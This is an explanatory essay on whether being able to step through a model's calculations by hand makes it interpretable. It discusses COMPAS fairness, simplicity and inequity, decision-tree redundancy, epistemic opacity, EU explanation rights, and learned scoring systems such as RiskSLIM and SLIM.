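ProPublica had criticised COMPAS because it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who were not arrested again that COMPAS had labelled as likely to reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of people who were arrested again that it had labelled as unlikely to reoffend.

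The age model also has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. The paper's abstract says the age model is as "unfair" as COMPAS by this measure, but the main text qualifies this, saying that COMPAS seems to be more unfair.

The gap arises because the black defendants in Broward County were younger. The model labels everyone under 25 as high-risk, and more of the black defendants were under 25, including more who were not arrested again. A reader would need to know the ages of the people in the county's records to predict the gap, and those aren't part of the model.

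Another definition of fairness compares error rates only among people of the same age, an option Rudin and colleagues mention. The age model is perfectly fair by this definition. It makes the same prediction for everyone of a given age, so black and white defendants of that age must have identical error rates. However, a policy that is harsh on young people will still affect more black defendants. Stepping through the model can't settle which definition is right, because people who disagree about that can still agree on every step.

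The researchers still favor transparency. They argue that people can debate a transparent model more productively because they can see that the dispute is about whether to use age. Critics of COMPAS spent years disputing what its formula was. This is a good reason to prefer the age model in a public argument, but the researchers found the gap in its error rates from the county's data rather than by stepping through the model.

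### Does simplicity itself cause unfairness?

Developers who want a model that people can follow often use fewer inputs or a shallower tree. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simplifying a model this way makes its decisions less fair. They consider an employer, lender or college that ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, *x*, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function *f*(*x*) gives the true value of the quality being selected for, such as how well a student will do.

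Their proof relies on four assumptions:

- Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, whichever group they belong to.
- Both groups include people with every combination of features.
- Different sets of applicants never have the same average value by coincidence.
- Higher-value features are always relatively rarer in group D. In symbols, if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′), then μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D), where μ is the share of all applicants with those features in that group.

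A simple model, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the others, and everyone in the cell gets its average value. Dropping inputs creates such cells, and so does stopping a decision tree before it has checked every feature. At least one cell has to combine people whose true values differ.

They judge a model by its efficiency, which is the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity, which is the share of them who come from group D. They prove that for every simple model, some other model is at least as efficient and at least as equitable whatever share of applicants is admitted, and is better on both for some shares. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple model that ignores it always makes the model more efficient and less equitable.

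They illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put numbers on the example, suppose the college has 100 places and 200 applicants with the same grades, 100 from group A and 100 from group D. A student with a strong essay is worth 10 points to the college, and one with a weak essay is worth 4. In group A, 60 students have strong essays, compared with 30 in group D.

| How the college chooses | Average value | Admitted from group D |
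|---|---|---|
| No essays, places drawn by lot | 6.7 | 50 |
| No essays, but group A first | 7.6 | 0 |
| Strong essays from group D first, then by lot | 7.3 | 59 |
| Everyone's essays | 9.4 | 36 |

If the college reads everyone's essays, it gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Once it stops reading them, group A has an average value of 7.6 and group D only 5.8, so a college that cares only about value has a reason to prefer group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to American laws that stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps because employers began to guess applicants' records from their race.

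The third row shows that a more complex rule can do better than the lottery on both average value and the number admitted from group D. The college picks out the 30 strong students in group D, whom the lottery had treated as average, and admits them first.

But this rule involves reading essays from only one group, which the law might forbid. Reading everyone's essays instead admits fewer students from group D than the lottery does. The proof shows that some better rule exists, and in this example that rule uses group membership. It therefore doesn't show that replacing a simple model with the most accurate one makes decisions more equitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing the use of group membership in the analysis because colleges and employers often take disadvantage into account, for example by considering where an applicant comes from.

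The fourth assumption is easy to question because it has to hold for every pair of feature combinations. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* calls it "quite restrictive" and shows that a similar result holds without it for simple models that ignore group membership. The paper also replaces equity with a measure that counts mistaken decisions and gives more weight to those that hurt group D, so the argument doesn't depend on treating every extra admission from group D as an improvement. The other three assumptions remain, including the assumption that group membership makes no difference once the features are known.

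A stronger reply is that a model can be easy to step through without being simple in this sense. A linear model that keeps all 15 inputs can give a different score to every combination of them, so it need not group different people together. The proof therefore doesn't cover it, though a person can still work through it in a few minutes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable, and that interpretable models may be easier to audit for bias. Their proof doesn't include a comparison of that benefit with the loss from simplification.

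The proof also doesn't establish how large the loss is. It compares a simple model with the best use of a true value that nobody can observe, whereas courts choose between models that exist. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, and a judge could work out the scores from some of these models without a calculator. A court that replaced COMPAS with one of them might lose no accuracy, and defendants could check their own scores. But the gap between black and white defendants probably wouldn't close, because a very simple model that used age and the number of earlier offences was just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

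## Following every step without understanding the model

Lipton's criterion is meant to capture a person's understanding of how a model works. But people can sometimes carry out every step of a model without understanding it, and sometimes understand a model without being able to carry out the steps, so the criterion is too weak in some cases and too strong in others.

### A clerk with a worksheet

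Suppose a clerk runs a linear model by hand. For each case the clerk receives five numbers, labelled *a* to *e*. The clerk multiplies them by 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21 (the weights from Slack and colleagues' worksheet), adds up the products and the constant 0.02, and writes "yes" if the total is at least 0. These eleven steps take less than a minute at five seconds each, so the clerk easily meets Lipton's criterion.

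But the clerk can't say what the model responds to. The company might be a hospital that predicts which patients will die, with *c* recording a history of asthma, or a lender, with *c* recording the number of earlier loans. The clerk would follow the same steps in either case. In the hospital's model, the −0.26 could reflect the pattern that doctors had to explain to the pneumonia modellers, and the clerk would have no reason to question it.

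A clerk who knows some algebra can work out more about how the inputs affect the answer. When all five inputs equal 10, the total is −3.58. Each extra unit of *a* adds 0.2, so raising *a* to 27.9 would bring the total to 0 and change the answer to "yes". The clerk can also see that *d* never affects the answer.

Even so, the worksheet doesn't show which input matters most. The weight on *c* is the largest in size, but if *c* can only be 0 or 1 while *b* ranges from 0 to 100, *c* changes the total by at most 0.26 and *b* by up to 9.

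The company could fix most of this by telling the clerk what the letters stand for. That works only if the inputs have names, and the deep features in Wong and colleagues' image classifiers had none.

### Whether a simulatable model is also decomposable

Under Lipton's definition of simulatability, the clerk's model is a counterexample to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' claim that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They require every input of a decomposable model to be readily interpretable, and the letters *a* to *e* are not.

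They could reply that they mean more by "simulatable", since their survey adds that a person must be able to think and reason about a simulatable model as a whole. If such reasoning requires meaningful inputs, the clerk's model isn't simulatable and the claim is true, but only by definition. The experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which people did arithmetic on meaningless letters, would then no longer count as a test of simulatability.

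The claim about algorithmic transparency has a similar problem. Suppose the developers found the clerk's six parameters by trying random numbers until the predictions were good enough. This search isn't guaranteed to reach a unique solution, so the model isn't algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, but the clerk's work is the same. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. The claim is more plausible under that description, though it doesn't cover training.

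Their own discussion of linear and logistic regression suggests that meeting the top level isn't enough for understanding. They write that these models clearly meet all three levels, but that non-experts may still need post-hoc explanations of them, mainly pictures.

A model can also be decomposable without being simulatable, so neither property guarantees the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that people can interpret parts of a model without understanding all of it. In a spam filter with 10,000 words, anyone can look up the weight on "prize" and see that it counts towards spam, but reading all the weights would take about 14 hours. However, the same paper describes linear models with hundreds of inputs and complex interactions as hard to interpret.

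### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Suppose the company is a lender and the clerk learns what the letters mean. The input *b* is the hour of the day when the customer applied. Someone who applies at eight in the evening gets a total 0.99 lower than someone who applies at nine in the morning with the same other inputs. The clerk now knows exactly how the model uses the hour, but doesn't know why the hour should matter.

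Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that calls for explanation have confused two problems. The first is that a decision may be inscrutable, meaning that the rules behind it are very complex and numerous, according to their definition as quoted by Strandburg (2019) in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*. A sensible description of the rules solves this problem. The second is that a model may be non-intuitive, meaning that people can't make sense of why its rules are what they are. Solving this problem requires a satisfying explanation of the reasons for the rules.

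Lipton's criterion addresses only inscrutability. The lender's model meets it because its rules fit on one line, but the model's use of the hour is non-intuitive. The spam filter is inscrutable because it has too many weights to read in a reasonable time, though most of them would make sense to anyone who read them.

The asthma rule was readable but non-intuitive. Its explanation came from the doctors, and nobody could have found it by repeating the calculation.

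Intuition isn't a reliable test of a rule either. The asthma pattern was real despite looking absurd, and the sensible-looking rule about living at one address turned away many people who would have repaid.

### Conditions that make no difference

Some of the conditions on a decision tree's path to a leaf may not affect the result, even though each step is a question in plain words and the path reads like a list of reasons.

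Suppose a lender's decision tree first checks whether the applicant owns a home. If so, it checks for missed payments and approves the applicant if there are none. In every other case, it checks the applicant's income and approves the applicant if it is high. The tree has four branching points and five paths.

| Path | Decision | Conditions that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Home, no missed payments | Approve | Both |
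| Home, missed payments, high income | Approve | High income |
| Home, missed payments, low income | Refuse | Missed payments and low income |
| No home, high income | Approve | High income |
| No home, low income | Refuse | Both |

The tree approves everyone with a high income, so when it approves a high-income home owner who has missed payments, the home ownership and missed payments make no difference. But a person who steps through the tree makes all three comparisons and would naturally give all three as reasons for the approval. Doing so could even suggest that the missed payments helped.

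Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva studied this kind of redundancy. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites their work to dispute the common view that the path through a decision tree explains its prediction, and reports that the number of redundant conditions on a path has no upper limit.

For example, suppose the lender approves anyone who has a high income or passes nine other checks. A tree can make the nine checks in turn and look at income as soon as one fails. If an applicant with a high income passes eight checks and fails the ninth, their path has ten comparisons, but only the last one, on income, matters. This tree has 18 branching points. With 99 checks, a path could have 100 comparisons of which only the one on income matters.

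The lender could shorten these paths by checking income first, but no tree for the smaller example can avoid redundancy completely. Either a high income or a home with no missed payments is enough for approval. A tree without redundant conditions would need exactly two paths to approval, one for each. An applicant who met both conditions would then have to follow both paths, but a tree sends each applicant down only one.

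People can find redundant conditions by also checking the tree's other paths. In the small tree, a person only has to check that no path with a high income ends in a refusal, which takes less than a minute. For larger trees, *Logic-Based Explainability* mentions algorithms that find them efficiently.

Checking whether certain inputs settle a model's result can be far harder than running the model. With a single linear model, a person can check this easily by giving all the other inputs their least favourable values and seeing whether the result stays the same. But according to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), questions of this kind become intractable once an ensemble contains two linear models, unless the models are small. "Intractable" means that no known method answers them in reasonable time in every case as the number of inputs grows.

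Running two linear models with 50 inputs each takes about 200 steps, or 17 minutes by hand. If the inputs are yes-or-no questions, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations of answers. The result concerns the hardest cases, so many real ensembles may be easier, and a clever method may not need to try every combination. But it shows that someone can be able to compute a prediction without being able to find out which inputs were responsible for it.

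### Checking every step of a simulation

Philosophers of science met a similar problem with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation.

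This is close to the opposite of Lipton's criterion. Both depend on who the person is and concern getting through the elements of a process. San Pedro (2020) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which would also suit a criterion that depends on how much time someone has.

Humphreys himself quotes a passage from the physicist Steven Weinberg that gives reason to doubt that knowing the elements is enough for understanding. Weinberg imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. He wrote that it would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and he asked how anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

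Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition is unclear and too narrow. The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each point in time, scientists can know them, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each is relevant.

Durán and Formanek had proposed a clearer version, in which a computation is opaque if people can't check by hand that it is correct. They took the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart accepts that this version is no longer unclear but finds it too narrow.

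To show why, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may still not see how they are connected. For example, she may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step and had exceeded 0.8 one step earlier, without realising that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Beisbart concludes that she lacks understanding.

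Beisbart distinguishes a simulation's output, such as the number 0.44, from its outcome, such as a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres. The clerk has only outputs, so even a clerk who knows algebra, and may see very well how the numbers are connected, doesn't know what they are about. Susan knows what they are about but may not see how they are connected.

Participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues had a small-scale version of Susan's problem. Many who had run the neural network correctly still gave the wrong output when one input changed slightly, even though they had their own calculations in front of them.

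Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Here "understand" includes being able to work out how a slightly different starting point would change the outcome, and what different starting point would lead to a given outcome. His example is the climate model HadCM3, which predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood this result could say roughly what would happen with different assumptions about clouds, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres, but both are extremely difficult to do.

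Simple rules don't always make a model easy to understand. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. At five seconds a cell, a person could work out the next state of a ten-by-ten grid in about eight minutes. Yet Beisbart considers these simulations opaque, because it is very hard to understand how their patterns arise.

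Beisbart discusses the objection that scientists can find out what would happen under different conditions by running the simulation again. He replies that this often takes too much computing time, and cites an estimate that one simulated month of a low-resolution version of HadCM3 takes about four hours on one type of processor. Rerunning the simulation also tends to give only a rough idea of how the outcome depends on the conditions.

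The reply is much weaker for small models. With the clerk's model, updating the total for a changed input takes seconds, so a person can soon learn how the prediction depends on each input. When each run is short, a person can do enough of them to understand the model better, even though stepping through a model isn't the same as understanding it.

### Knowing the algorithm without tracing it

People can also understand a computation that is too long to carry out by hand. Suppose a program sorts a million names by splitting the list in half, sorting each half the same way, and merging the two sorted halves. This takes up to about 20 million comparisons, which would take a person three years of nonstop work. But anyone who follows the description knows how the program works and can see why the result will be in order.

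Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, has a name for this kind of knowledge. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

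Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what calculation their two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were both supposed to do, but they discovered errors in the code only when a team compared the packages' results. Reading the program alone won't reveal errors that are in neither the algorithm nor the code, such as data corrupted by cosmic rays in a telescope carried by a balloon.

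Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner whose COMPAS form had a wrong entry, knew what had gone wrong when COMPAS calculated his score, but he didn't know the formula.

Creel considers Lipton's criterion an improvement on Humphreys's account because it sets a time limit and uses the calculation as its unit instead of the line of code. But she objects that being able to trace one input to its output doesn't make the whole model transparent. A program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest is far too complex. The model would then count as transparent only because of its simplest path.

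When the claim covers every input, the inequality *N* × *s* ≤ *T* uses the longest path, which deals with the error message. Creel grants that Lipton may have meant every path, since his wording allows it, but she doesn't think this goes far enough. There may be infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can learn how a system behaves by following them one at a time. A person needs to know how the system's parts fit together to predict its behaviour, and especially to find out what caused unexpected behaviour.

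Her example is a neural network small enough that a person could trace how every node responds to a new image. The person would arrive at the right classification, but they wouldn't know how much each node had contributed or why the network had classified the image correctly. They would therefore lack functional transparency.

How much of this knowledge someone needs depends on what they want to do. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe Sullivan's argument that scientists can use a model to understand the world without knowing how the computer carries out a known task, such as calculating a factorial. She sees uncertainty about how the model relates to the thing it models as the greater obstacle. A dermatologist who wants to learn about melanoma from a neural network may therefore gain more from evidence that the network responds to real features of the disease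 than from a list of its multiplications.

### Why linear models and trees make sense to people

If stepping through a model isn't what makes it understandable, something else must explain why people find small linear models and small trees easy to understand. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks for the explanation in the function a model computes, meaning how its predictions depend on its inputs, and largely leaves aside how it computes them. He mentions simulatability in a footnote, describing it as people's ability to compute a linear model's output efficiently.

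According to Räz, people grasp a linear model through the form of its function. Each input contributes separately, and the contributions add up. The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves near one point knows how it behaves near any other.

A person who knows that the model is linear can learn everything about the clerk's function without seeing the worksheet, as long as they can enter inputs and read off the total. One run with every input at 0 gives the constant. Five more runs, each with one input at 1 and the rest at 0, give the weights once the constant is subtracted. A computer can do all six runs, so the person never does any of the model's multiplications.

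A tree doesn't allow this kind of inference. It divides the possible inputs into regions and makes the same prediction throughout each region. Knowing its prediction in one region doesn't help a reader work out its predictions in the others. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 regions. People understand a small tree because the diagram shows all the regions at once. This is true even with many input variables, since people can ignore any that the tree never checks.

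Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain both cases and didn't find one. The function a tree computes is usually not linear, smooth or even continuous, because its predictions jump at the borders between regions. The only functions that both types of model can compute are constants, which give the same prediction for every input. He concludes that there are two separate ways for a model to be interpretable.

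He also compares two types of model that are more flexible. In a generalised additive model, like the one for pneumonia, each input can have a curve of almost any shape, but in the basic version the inputs don't interact. The other type, MARS, uses simple bent lines and can multiply them together. One term might be (*x*₁ − 3) × (5 − *x*₂), with any negative bracket replaced by 0. Raising *x*₁ from 4 to 5 then adds 4 to the prediction if *x*₂ is 1, but only 1 if *x*₂ is 4 and nothing if *x*₂ is 6.

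A person can calculate this term in five steps. Describing what *x*₁ does to the prediction is harder, because the answer depends on *x*₂. Räz uses such comparisons to derive four things that make a model less interpretable: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions between inputs. An operation count mainly reflects the first two, so people can understand one model much better than another with the same count.

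A model can also do well on one of the four and poorly on another, which makes it hard to rank models on a single scale. A small tree can involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to grasp, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Lipton suspected that the term "interpretability" was ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, but mathematicians can still tell whether a particular proof works. Similarly, he thinks people can say clearly what they understand about a particular model.

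Räz's account is a limited guide to what people need. It covers the function but not whether the model is right about the world, so the clerk's function would be highly interpretable even with the letters *a* to *e*. He also agrees with Lipton that people can fail to grasp a linear model when it has too many inputs. Someone may know that a model with 10,000 inputs is linear, and what follows from that, without any overall picture of what it does.

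### What a refused customer is entitled to know

A practical version of this question had to be settled in European law, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. A company could try to satisfy that right by handing over its formula or a list of every step.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of all the steps would be enough. It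 suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

So a company can't meet this duty just by letting a customer step through its model. The ruling probably matters less for very small models, because the court objected that formulas and lists of steps are not concise and intelligible. Unlike a lender that uses the linear model with 10,000 inputs, a lender that approves anyone who has lived at one address for three years can describe every step in one sentence.

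The court's suggestion is close to what Beisbart means by understanding, since it concerns what would have happened with different inputs. In the tree example, one applicant owns a home, has missed payments and has a low income. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her if she had missed no payments or had a high income. This explanation is shorter than the path, leaves out the irrelevant fact that she owns a home, and is more useful to her if she wants to apply again.

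Beisbart and Räz argued in 2022 that the right to an explanation is mainly about justification. People affected by a decision want to know the reasons for it, and a company can give those without explaining everything about how its model works.

Telling a customer what would have changed the result may still not give her a reason she can accept. Selbst and Barocas observe that existing laws, including the European regulation, focus almost entirely on making rules less inscrutable. A customer refused by the clerk's lender could learn that she would have got the loan if she had applied at nine in the morning, and still not know what the hour has to do with repayment.

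## What the criterion rules out

Developers who may only use models that people can step through have to give up any larger model that predicts better. How much accuracy they lose depends mostly on the kind of data. Small models often do about as well as large ones on tables of facts about patients, borrowers or defendants, but they do much worse on photographs and text.

### Accuracy on tables of data

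Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. Once analysts have prepared such data well, she writes, deep neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

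Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data was messy, and some of the accounting records for cables went back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find problems in the data, then processing it again. The most accurate models they found this way were sparse.

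Credit scoring is another case. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and one of them, an additive model she had helped build, won a prize.

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the records from Broward County, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A judge who reads the rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

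The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about large learned models, because experts designed COMPAS rather than producing it with a standard learning algorithm. Better evidence comes from the studies she cites in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate small models in many fields. Limited data is usually not enough to single out one best model, so many different models come close to the highest accuracy. She calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a person can read. This makes it worthwhile to search for an accurate small model, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

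Her notion of interpretability is also broader than simulatability. She thinks each field needs its own definition, and she counts some image classifiers with millions of parameters as interpretable. She reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but that doesn't mean a model people can step through would have been enough.

In the magazine version of his paper, Lipton warns, by contrast, that transparent models may help to win doctors' trust in the short term, but that this could conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care. He advises people who give up predictive power for transparency to make sure the choice is justified and isn't just a concession to institutions that dislike new methods. His advice is compatible with Rudin's claim that developers often don't have to give up any predictive power, because it applies to the cases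 where they do.

### How a computer learns a scoring system

Many doctors already step through models by hand. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has four points, and a table lists the risk for that score as 8.5%. The calculation takes well under a minute.

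A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other scores come from data, usually by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Rounding can badly distort the scores. Suppose the weights on four yes-or-no inputs are 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Rounded, they become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Someone with the last three features then scores 0, although their original total of 1.2 was close to the 1.4 of someone with only the first. Developers can avoid most of this distortion by multiplying the weights by 10 before they round, but then people have to add larger numbers.

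Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a method called RiskSLIM that looks for the best whole numbers directly. It chooses the points, each from −10 to 10, that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−*y* × score)) + λ × (number of inputs used).

Here *y* is 1 for people in the training data who had the outcome and −1 for those who didn't, and the score includes a constant. The first term penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. If the model gives someone a 73% risk and the outcome happens, the penalty for that person is 0.31. If the model gave them a 12% risk, the penalty is 2.13. The second term adds a fixed amount, λ, for each input. With λ at 0.01, the method includes an input only if doing so lowers the average penalty by at least 0.01.

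RiskSLIM produced a score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five lines, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A person aged 18 to 24 gets one point, a person aged 40 or over loses one, and the other lines add points for earlier arrests.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

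A 45-year-old with no earlier arrests scores −1, and a 22-year-old with none scores 1. To convert a score to a risk, you subtract 1 and apply the logistic function. This is the only step that needs a calculator, and users can skip it because the developers can print the risk for each of the six possible scores in advance.

Such a score is quick to use but hard to find, because there are about 760 billion ways to pick five of 33 inputs and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to 10. RiskSLIM therefore works with a simpler approximation of the penalty that is never higher than the real one. If the approximate penalty of every candidate in a group is higher than the real penalty of the best score found so far, RiskSLIM can discard the group without checking each member. It refines the approximation as it searches.

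When the search finishes, it has also proved that no other score of the permitted kind fits the training data better. Ustun and Rudin call this a certificate of optimality. If a small model predicts badly, developers who have a certificate know that the cause is their restrictions, such as allowing too few inputs, and not a search that missed a better score. They can then measure how much each restriction worsens the fit.

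### Five inputs or thirty

In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) measured this loss with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, using a related method called SLIM. They had records of 1,922 patients, 77% of whom had sleep apnea, with 33 yes-or-no inputs for each patient. The doctors wanted a score that used at most five inputs, gave a false alarm for at most 20% of patients without sleep apnea, and never treated a known risk factor as protective.

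The resulting score adds four points for being at least 60 years old, four for high blood pressure, two for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, and another two if the BMI is at least 40. It subtracts six points for women. The model predicts sleep apnea if the total is above 1.

| Method | Inputs in the final model | Cases of apnea found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
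| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Support vector machine (opaque) | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% |

The percentages are averages over ten tests on held-out patients. Of 1,000 patients with apnea, the opaque model would detect about 29 more than the five-line score, but the results varied so much between tests that this gap could be chance. Elastic net, a more common way to get a sparse linear model, also met the doctors' conditions but missed far more patients, so how many patients a small model misses depends heavily on the method developers use to find it.

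Ridge regression, a linear model, found the most cases. Its inputs are all yes or no, so a person has to add at most 30 weights and a constant, which takes about two and a half minutes at five seconds a step. If the five-line score loses accuracy, then, it is because the doctors limited it to five inputs. A higher limit would still have met Lipton's criterion.

The doctors had good reason for their limit, since they wanted colleagues to understand the score quickly, but even a five-line model can be misunderstood. The team wrote that the model predicts apnea for a woman only if she has a BMI of at least 40 and either has high blood pressure or is at least 60. This is wrong, because a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a BMI of 25 gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, which is enough for the model to predict apnea. Stepping through her case takes seconds and reveals the mistake.

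### Where small models fall behind

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, far more data than in any of these examples. The methods predict a yes-or-no answer for 79 of the datasets and a number for the other 137.

For yes-or-no predictions, the methods performed too similarly for a clear ranking. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of generalised additive model, did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes did badly. Logistic regression and decision trees of at most six levels fell between them, with similar results. On problems like these, a developer who chooses the model that is easiest to step through will often lose little performance compared with other interpretable methods.

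The choice of model mattered much more for predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines did best, and plain linear models and small trees were in the lowest group. The gap was widest on data where the outcome doesn't vary linearly with the inputs.

Even there, a short model could do well. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did not do significantly worse than explainable boosting machines in a direct comparison. Its formulas had at most 70 parts, so at five seconds a part, a person could work through the longest in about six minutes, or longer if it contained logarithms and sines. But symbolic regression fell behind on the largest datasets. Tripling its training time on ten of them made almost no difference, so Billa and colleagues blame its strong preference for short formulas. With more data, a longer formula could have captured finer patterns.

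Small models can also take more computing time to train. One method searches for the sparsest tree that still predicts well. It produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long.

The comparison can't show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding opaque models, because it includes none. Billa and colleagues conclude that interpretable methods can be competitive and cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off, but that study mainly covers additive models. On the pneumonia data from the 1990s, the neural network did much better than logistic regression, so the accuracy gap can be large even on tabular data.

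Billa and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's properties, such as its size, which method would do better. This worked fairly well for tasks that involve predicting a number, but hardly at all for yes-or-no tasks. Developers therefore have to measure the loss on their own data.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Neither proposal defines what counts as interpretable. If the law required a model that a defendant could step through in ten minutes, it would exclude many of the additive and image models that Rudin recommends.

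### Photographs and text

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A linear model that used each number once would need about 300,000 multiplications and additions. At five seconds each, these would take a person more than ten 40-hour weeks. Nearly everyone would consider that unreasonably long, so the model would fail the criterion. It would still be poor at recognising objects, because you can tell almost nothing about what is in a picture from the value of a single pixel.

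Using fewer inputs can make a model of tabular data easier to step through, but this doesn't work for images. A doctor can manage with five of 33 facts about a patient, whereas five pixels aren't enough to recognise a bird. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and suggests a different kind of interpretability for images. She describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the one with the highest total.

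According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from, and the comparisons are part of the model's actual calculation. A person could do the final addition by hand, but they would have to accept each similarity as given, because a deep network computes it. The same is true of the features in the image classifiers with a small last layer. The model as a whole therefore still fails Lipton's criterion.

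The criterion also rules out large language models, since a person would need thousands of years to step through the computation behind a single token.

### Can a person follow a model that is better than people?

These examples might suggest that a model people can step through can never be better than people at its task, since anyone who can carry out all its calculations in reasonable time can give the same answers. By that reasoning, a program that plays a board game better than any human would have to fail the criterion, because otherwise a human could play just as well by following it.

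Awkwardly, the criterion would rule out some programs that people understand well. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, chooses a move by playing out many continuations of the game and recording which moves tend to win. Many people could learn the method in an afternoon. But if the program plays out 1,000 continuations of 50 moves each, a person who needs five seconds per move would take about 69 hours to step through a single decision.

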